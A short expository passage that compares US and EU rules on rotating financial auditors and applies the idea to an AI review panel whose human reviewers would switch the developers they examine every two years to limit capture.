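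Laws on financial audits differ in whom they require to rotate. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the partner leading a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but allowed the audit firm to stay. The European Union's audit regulation of 2014 set a basic limit of ten years on the firm itself, with some extensions. If only the partner changes, the firm keeps its files and knowledge of the company, but it also still has an interest in keeping the client. Replacing the firm removes the old firm's interest, but the new one has to learn about the company from the beginning. European law reduces this problem by requiring the outgoing auditor to give its replacement access to relevant information about the company and its latest audit.

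An AI review panel could rotate assignments more often than members. Reviewers might serve staggered six-year terms but switch developers every two years. They would still have a future on the panel to protect, and colleagues could help newcomers apply the same standard. A reviewer who went easy on a developer would know that a colleague would soon examine the same file, and the developer could not be sure the colleague would accept a similar arrangement.
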